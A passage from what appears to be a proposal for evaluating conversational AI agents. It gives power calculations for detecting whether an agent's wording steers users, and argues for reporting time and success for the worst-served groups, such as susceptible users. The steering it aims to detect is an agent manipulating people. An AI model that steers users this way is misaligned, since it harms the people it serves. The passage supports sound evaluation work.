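A shift near zero means the agent's wording isn't making its work easier. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 20 users per wording. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 350. This step is a proposal. It needs real people, or simulated users known to be about as persuadable as real people, and a neutral rewrite that a second person has checked. It misses steering through statements or drafts, which step 3 can catch.

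7. Report results for the worst-served users as well as the average. An average of three minutes could mean that everyone spends three minutes, or that 90% spend one minute and 10% spend twenty-one. Choose the groups before the test, such as people who give short answers, people who don't know the details, and people who are easily persuaded. Picking out the slowest tenth afterwards would make any agent look bad, because some conversations go wrong by chance. The telephone benchmark already reported results separately for unforthcoming callers, and the experiment on user ratings did so for susceptible users. Reporting time, success on the original goal and the shift from step 6 for each group is a proposal. Success should also be the average over single runs, since a user who asks for a hotel gets one attempt, not the best of three.
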